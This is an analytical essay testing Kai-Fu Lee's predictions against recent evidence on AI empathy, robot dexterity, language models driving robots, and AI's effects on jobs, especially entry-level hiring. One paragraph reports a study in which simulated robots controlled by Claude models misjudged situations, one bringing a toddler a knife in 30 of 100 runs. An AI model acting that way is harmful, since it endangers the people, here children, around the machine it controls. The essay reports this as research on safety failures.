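If the standard is making someone feel understood, this is fairly strong evidence against Lee's claim about machines. It is weaker evidence that a chatbot could replace a therapist. The trial had no group treated by a human therapist, so it cannot show whether the chatbot or a therapist would have helped more, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary. The participants had also volunteered for treatment by a chatbot, so their attitudes towards it are a poor guide to the public's.

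### What people value once they know

Lee's claim about people has better support. Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, published in 2025. Participants described an emotional situation and received a supportive reply written by AI. Those who were told that a human had written it found it more empathic and supportive than the others did. The difference was largest when the reply expressed shared feeling or care, and much smaller when it mainly showed understanding. Participants who suspected that a human had used AI also rated the reply lower.

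People who wanted emotional engagement also consistently chose a human over AI. So human care offers something that better wording cannot supply, and customers may pay extra for it. A therapist who uses AI to write messages to patients without telling them risks losing some of what human care offers.

People can prefer humans and still use machines. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, from November 2026. The 33% had at least tried the fake empathy that Lee expected people to reject for decades.

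About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so most do not seem to have given up on human company. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey cannot show whether lonely people turn to AI or AI makes them lonelier. In laboratory studies, participants can choose between a person and a chatbot. Many people don't have that choice, because nobody else may be available at two in the morning or during months on a waiting list.

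Lee's more recent argument about trust concerns people's safety and their children, and talking to a chatbot about a bad day does not test it. For now, there are practical reasons for the distrust. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in the same six everyday situations, once in text and once controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. As robots, they often misread their surroundings, and the smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these are not rates to expect in a real home. But the results show that a model's good judgement in conversation does not guarantee that it will act safely around children when it controls a robot.

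### Sorting brackets in a car factory

Lee expected AI's dexterity to improve but not to reach mastery. On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new version of Google DeepMind's model for controlling robots. DeepMind had tried it in Apptronik's humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, the robot takes metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the production line needs them and puts each into the right container. One model keeps track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moves the arms and hands.

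The robot's success rate was 96%. If that is the rate per bracket, it would get ten in a row right about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), and someone would have to check for mistakes. 凤凰网 reports that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the speed of the line. A factory would need all three to work out whether the robot is cheaper than a worker. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

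The parts, the containers and the order are known in advance, so this is routine manual work. It makes Lee's forecast about warehouse pickers more plausible, but it is only a small step towards working in the cluttered and unfamiliar places where he expected humans to keep their advantage.

DeepMind's results on other tasks vary more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports several for the new model, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports some for its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, which DeepMind released earlier in 2026.

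| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% (previously 0%) |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% (previously 29%) |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% (previously 0%) |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
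| Tying a rubbish bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Gemini Robotics 2 | 40% |

When the earlier model came out, DeepMind robotics director Kanishka Rao said true dexterity was still a distant goal, The Next Web reports. Rao added that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after a mistake or two.

### Language models at the controls

Ordinary language models can now control robots too, by using images from the robot's camera and writing code to move it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout.

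GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. The models did much worse at household chores. Across all of them, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine and left it there. Because the rooms changed, this test was closer to Lee's "unfamiliar places" than the Mercedes trial was, but it took place in a simulation, where dropping a plate does no damage.

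*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of Astra's predecessor in 12 existing benchmarks and on eight real robot set-ups. In one benchmark, success roughly tripled when the model was allowed ten times as many steps, because it detected its mistakes and tried again. On a real robot, mechanical limits, safety rules and time constraints restrict such retries. The model was good at picking things up from a table but had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. In a trial where the surroundings kept changing while the model computed its next action, its observations could be out of date by the time it acted, and it sometimes failed to keep track of side effects, such as a refrigerator door it had left open.

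The researchers concluded that GPT-6 Astra had mostly reached competence in physical tasks but was not yet practical. Cost is a large part of the problem. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models, reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). These figures include failed attempts, so a single attempt takes around three minutes and costs more than $11.

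It may soon cost less. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in three months. If the recent pace lasted another year, the top system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, for about $12 each, but at the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them.

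The faster projection is uncertain because it rests on three months of data and largely on two models. Forecasts about robots have also often been too optimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. Even so, robots will probably be able to do laundry before 2041 unless progress slows for a long time. Lee's forecast is more likely to hold for plumbing, where a mistake can flood a house.

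## Who has lost work since 2022

Freelancers on online platforms were among the first workers to lose measurable amounts of work to generative AI. A client who starts using ChatGPT can post fewer jobs the next month, while an employer has to dismiss someone or wait for them to leave. Most employees are also harder to replace because they attend meetings, manage people and deal with clients as well. Platforms record contracts and payments in detail, so researchers could measure the change within months.

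### Copyeditors and logo designers

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, one of the largest of these platforms. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they compare freelancers whose work the new tools could do with freelancers in fields the tools seemed unlikely to affect, before and after each launch. After ChatGPT's release, copyeditors, proofreaders and others who work mainly with text won about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less. Graphic designers and similar freelancers lost as much after two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, came out earlier in 2022. Each group lost work after the launch of the tool that could replace it, so a general slump in freelancing is an unlikely explanation.

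The real losses may have been larger. The comparison group included data entry, which tops the ILO's exposure ranking. If ChatGPT reduced the demand for data entry too, the comparison understates its effect on copyeditors. The data also cover only the first six to eight months after each launch, and the losses were still growing at the end of that period.

In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu report a much larger fall. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding jobs on a leading platform had fallen 21% relative to postings for jobs that rely on manual skills. In a 2024 working-paper version, they also linked image generators to a 17% fall in postings for image work. Postings can fall much further than contracts per freelancer because some postings never lead to a contract, and because the freelancers who stay can pick up work from those who leave.

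On Upwork, freelancers with the best ratings and track records lost more contracts and income than others in the same occupation. Hui, Reshef and Zhou suggest that a cheaper freelancer using ChatGPT can now come close to the quality clients used to pay extra for.

Lee's account of why jobs disappear fits these platforms better than his list of safe jobs does. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, argues that standardised work such as translation and logo design is most at risk, while freelancers with complex expertise adapt. Logo design is creative in the everyday sense, but it has the clear goal and plentiful data that Lee expected to make work easy to automate. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted one platform's job postings into 116 skill groups. After ChatGPT's release, demand grew only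 for skills that it complemented or did not affect.

### A call centre where novices gained most

Lee's clearest example of a doomed job was telemarketing, and he later added customer service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a large call centre that gave its support agents an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), the assistant raised productivity by 15% overall. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% more problems an hour, while the most skilled did not improve and the quality of their replies fell slightly.

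This is augmentation, but a company whose agents are 15% more productive can handle the same number of calls with about 13% fewer of them (1 − 1/1.15). US payroll records suggest that employers have favored veterans over beginners, even though beginners cost less and the assistant brings them closer to the veterans' level. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found a substantial fall in employment among young customer service workers since late 2022. According to SIEPR, employment among older ones stayed fairly stable or grew.

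Companies may have moved from assisting customer service agents to automating their work. In data on the use of Anthropic's Claude from September 2025 to April 2026, customer service was among the occupations where people most often handed whole tasks to it. Lee's forecast for customer service is partly right so far, because the youngest workers have lost work but older ones mostly have not.

### Fewer first jobs

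The payroll study is the most direct test yet of Lee's prediction that entry-level work would disappear first. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with over 26 million workers. The researchers tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' middle exposure score, based on GPT-4's ratings.

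Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the most exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, they would have employed 110 young people for every 100 in 2022. They employed 89, a shortfall of 19% (1 − 89/110). The study's headline number is this shortfall, not the actual fall of about 11%. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% a year earlier.

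Among workers aged 35 to 49, however, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in even the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Software developers follow the same pattern by age, although Lee did not count them among the routine jobs. SIEPR reports that employment fell notably among the youngest developers, while it stayed fairly stable or grew among older ones. Total employment in occupations that involve a lot of coding is still growing, though more slowly. Online advertisements for developers grew faster than those for other jobs in the year to July 2026.

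Lee saw entry-level jobs as vulnerable because they involve routine work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a different reason. New graduates bring mostly codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and language models learned from the same texts. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, learned through practice. If this is right, a junior job can be varied and interesting and still be at risk. The evidence for this is thin. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for education.

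They have better evidence on how people use AI, from Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. They used it to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where people mostly use it to learn, check or refine their work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of delegation. The difference shrank with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people made more use of AI to learn, check or refine their work.

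Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Those already in jobs exposed to AI did not leave or lose them more often than before. Leaving a job unfilled because AI does the work is still displacement, even though no one is dismissed. The job reallocators in Chen's story work from companies' layoff plans, so they would miss most of the people affected here, who were never hired.

Some companies announce layoffs and blame AI. SIEPR notes that economists and industry leaders are sceptical, because some of these companies hired too many people during the pandemic or want to free up cash for AI investments. DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's treasury directorate, found that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, but it also warned that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons.

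### Whether AI caused the gap

Hiring of young people in exposed jobs weakened before AI could do much of their work. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations was falling between those two events. Companies were also correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made beginners less attractive to employers because they learn more slowly away from colleagues.

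Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, holding other differences constant.

| What the researchers held constant | How far young people's employment growth in the most exposed jobs lagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Suitability for remote work | 15 points |
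| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

By this test, interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work explains only a little. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations. Education explains much more of it. With interest rates, remote work and education all held constant, the 95% range runs from a lag of 19 points to a lead of 3, so the estimate is consistent with no gap.

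The main difficulty is interpreting the education result. Graduate jobs and exposed jobs are largely the same jobs, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If young graduates are struggling for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate, which holds education constant, is better. If AI has reduced graduate work, holding education constant removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. In occupations with few graduates, employment also fell in the most exposed jobs while it grew in the least exposed, which supports the AI explanation.

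A correction after the pandemic explains less. By mid-2020, the most exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019, but they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss erased the gain by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards, leaving these jobs well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed jobs lagged by 13 points in the payroll sample but by only 2 points in a large national survey, and the 2-point lag could be due to chance. The results match closely in professional, information and financial services, where the lag was over 20 points in both sources, and differ mainly in education, health care and public administration.

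AI probably caused some of the gap, especially in office work and since 2024. SIEPR points out that, with extra controls, the fall among young workers only becomes noticeable in 2024, when more companies were using AI and the models were far better than in 2022. But 19% is too high an estimate of AI's effect on young people's jobs across the whole economy, given how much the number shrinks under some of these checks.

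### Sweden, France and Denmark

Swedish researchers found a smaller effect using records of the country's entire workforce from 2019 to June 2025. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer. Because the comparison is within each employer, bad years at companies with many programmers cannot alone explain this relative fall. The researchers attribute the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

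In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied hiring on permanent contracts in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the central bank. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives the figures, which cover more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference shrinks with age, as in the US. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Hiring can therefore fall steeply while the number of people at work changes much less.

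The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Denmark. In a large study that SIEPR summarises, Humlum and Vestergaard linked data on workers' use of AI to their employers. AI changed what people did and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This is partly consistent with the American results, because the ADP records also show little change for most workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the average.

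### Why unemployment has hardly moved

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. McCrory also found that it had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers.

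SIEPR also reports that, since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

These numbers are good evidence against mass layoffs, but they are a poor measure of how many people fail to get a first job in their field. Unemployment statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last occupation. A graduate who never finds a programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer, and one who takes a café job instead does not count as unemployed at all. Among recent US graduates, unemployment reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

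Even so, the losses are smaller than people who build AI expected. In May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated" by then and that his intuitions had been "just off" (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*).

### Warehouses, lorries and care work

There is little sign yet of the losses Lee expected in manual work. The largest occupation in ADP's least exposed group is labourers who move freight and stock by hand. Forklift drivers, order fillers, lorry drivers and taxi drivers are also in the three less exposed groups. Combined employment in these three groups grew by 5% to 16% from late 2022 to June 2026, depending on workers' age. Growth in such a broad category could hide a decline in one occupation, so this is only weak evidence about warehouse pickers or drivers. Employment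 at the firms in the sample also grew about twice as fast as US employment overall, partly because the researchers included only firms that survived the whole period.

In 2021 Lee expected routine jobs in warehouses and offices to start disappearing together, but so far the measurable losses are in offices. That fits his 2024 view that AI would eliminate white-collar jobs faster than blue-collar ones. His forecast for warehouse pickers could still come true, since it runs to 2041.

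Nurses, nursing assistants, home health aides and childcare workers are all in the three groups that grew. Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, notes that the 2025 version of the payroll study found steady or rising employment in less exposed jobs such as home health aides. The growth in care jobs matches Lee's forecast, but an ageing population would raise demand for carers anyway, so it isn't evidence that AI is creating these jobs.

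### Half of all jobs by 2027

Lee's 2017 forecast that AI would replace half of all jobs within ten years has about a year left. US employers had 3.1% more people on their payrolls in June 2026 than in November 2022. In the ADP sample, the rate at which workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure to AI. If AI were displacing large numbers of people who then all found other work, total employment could still grow, but far more people would be leaving their jobs.

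The forecast was about the whole world, and these figures are American. Still, it would be surprising if AI had displaced half the workers elsewhere but spared a country that builds many of the leading models. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, however, so AI may not have caused the growth. According to the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 20% of firms use AI. Only 5% report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses.
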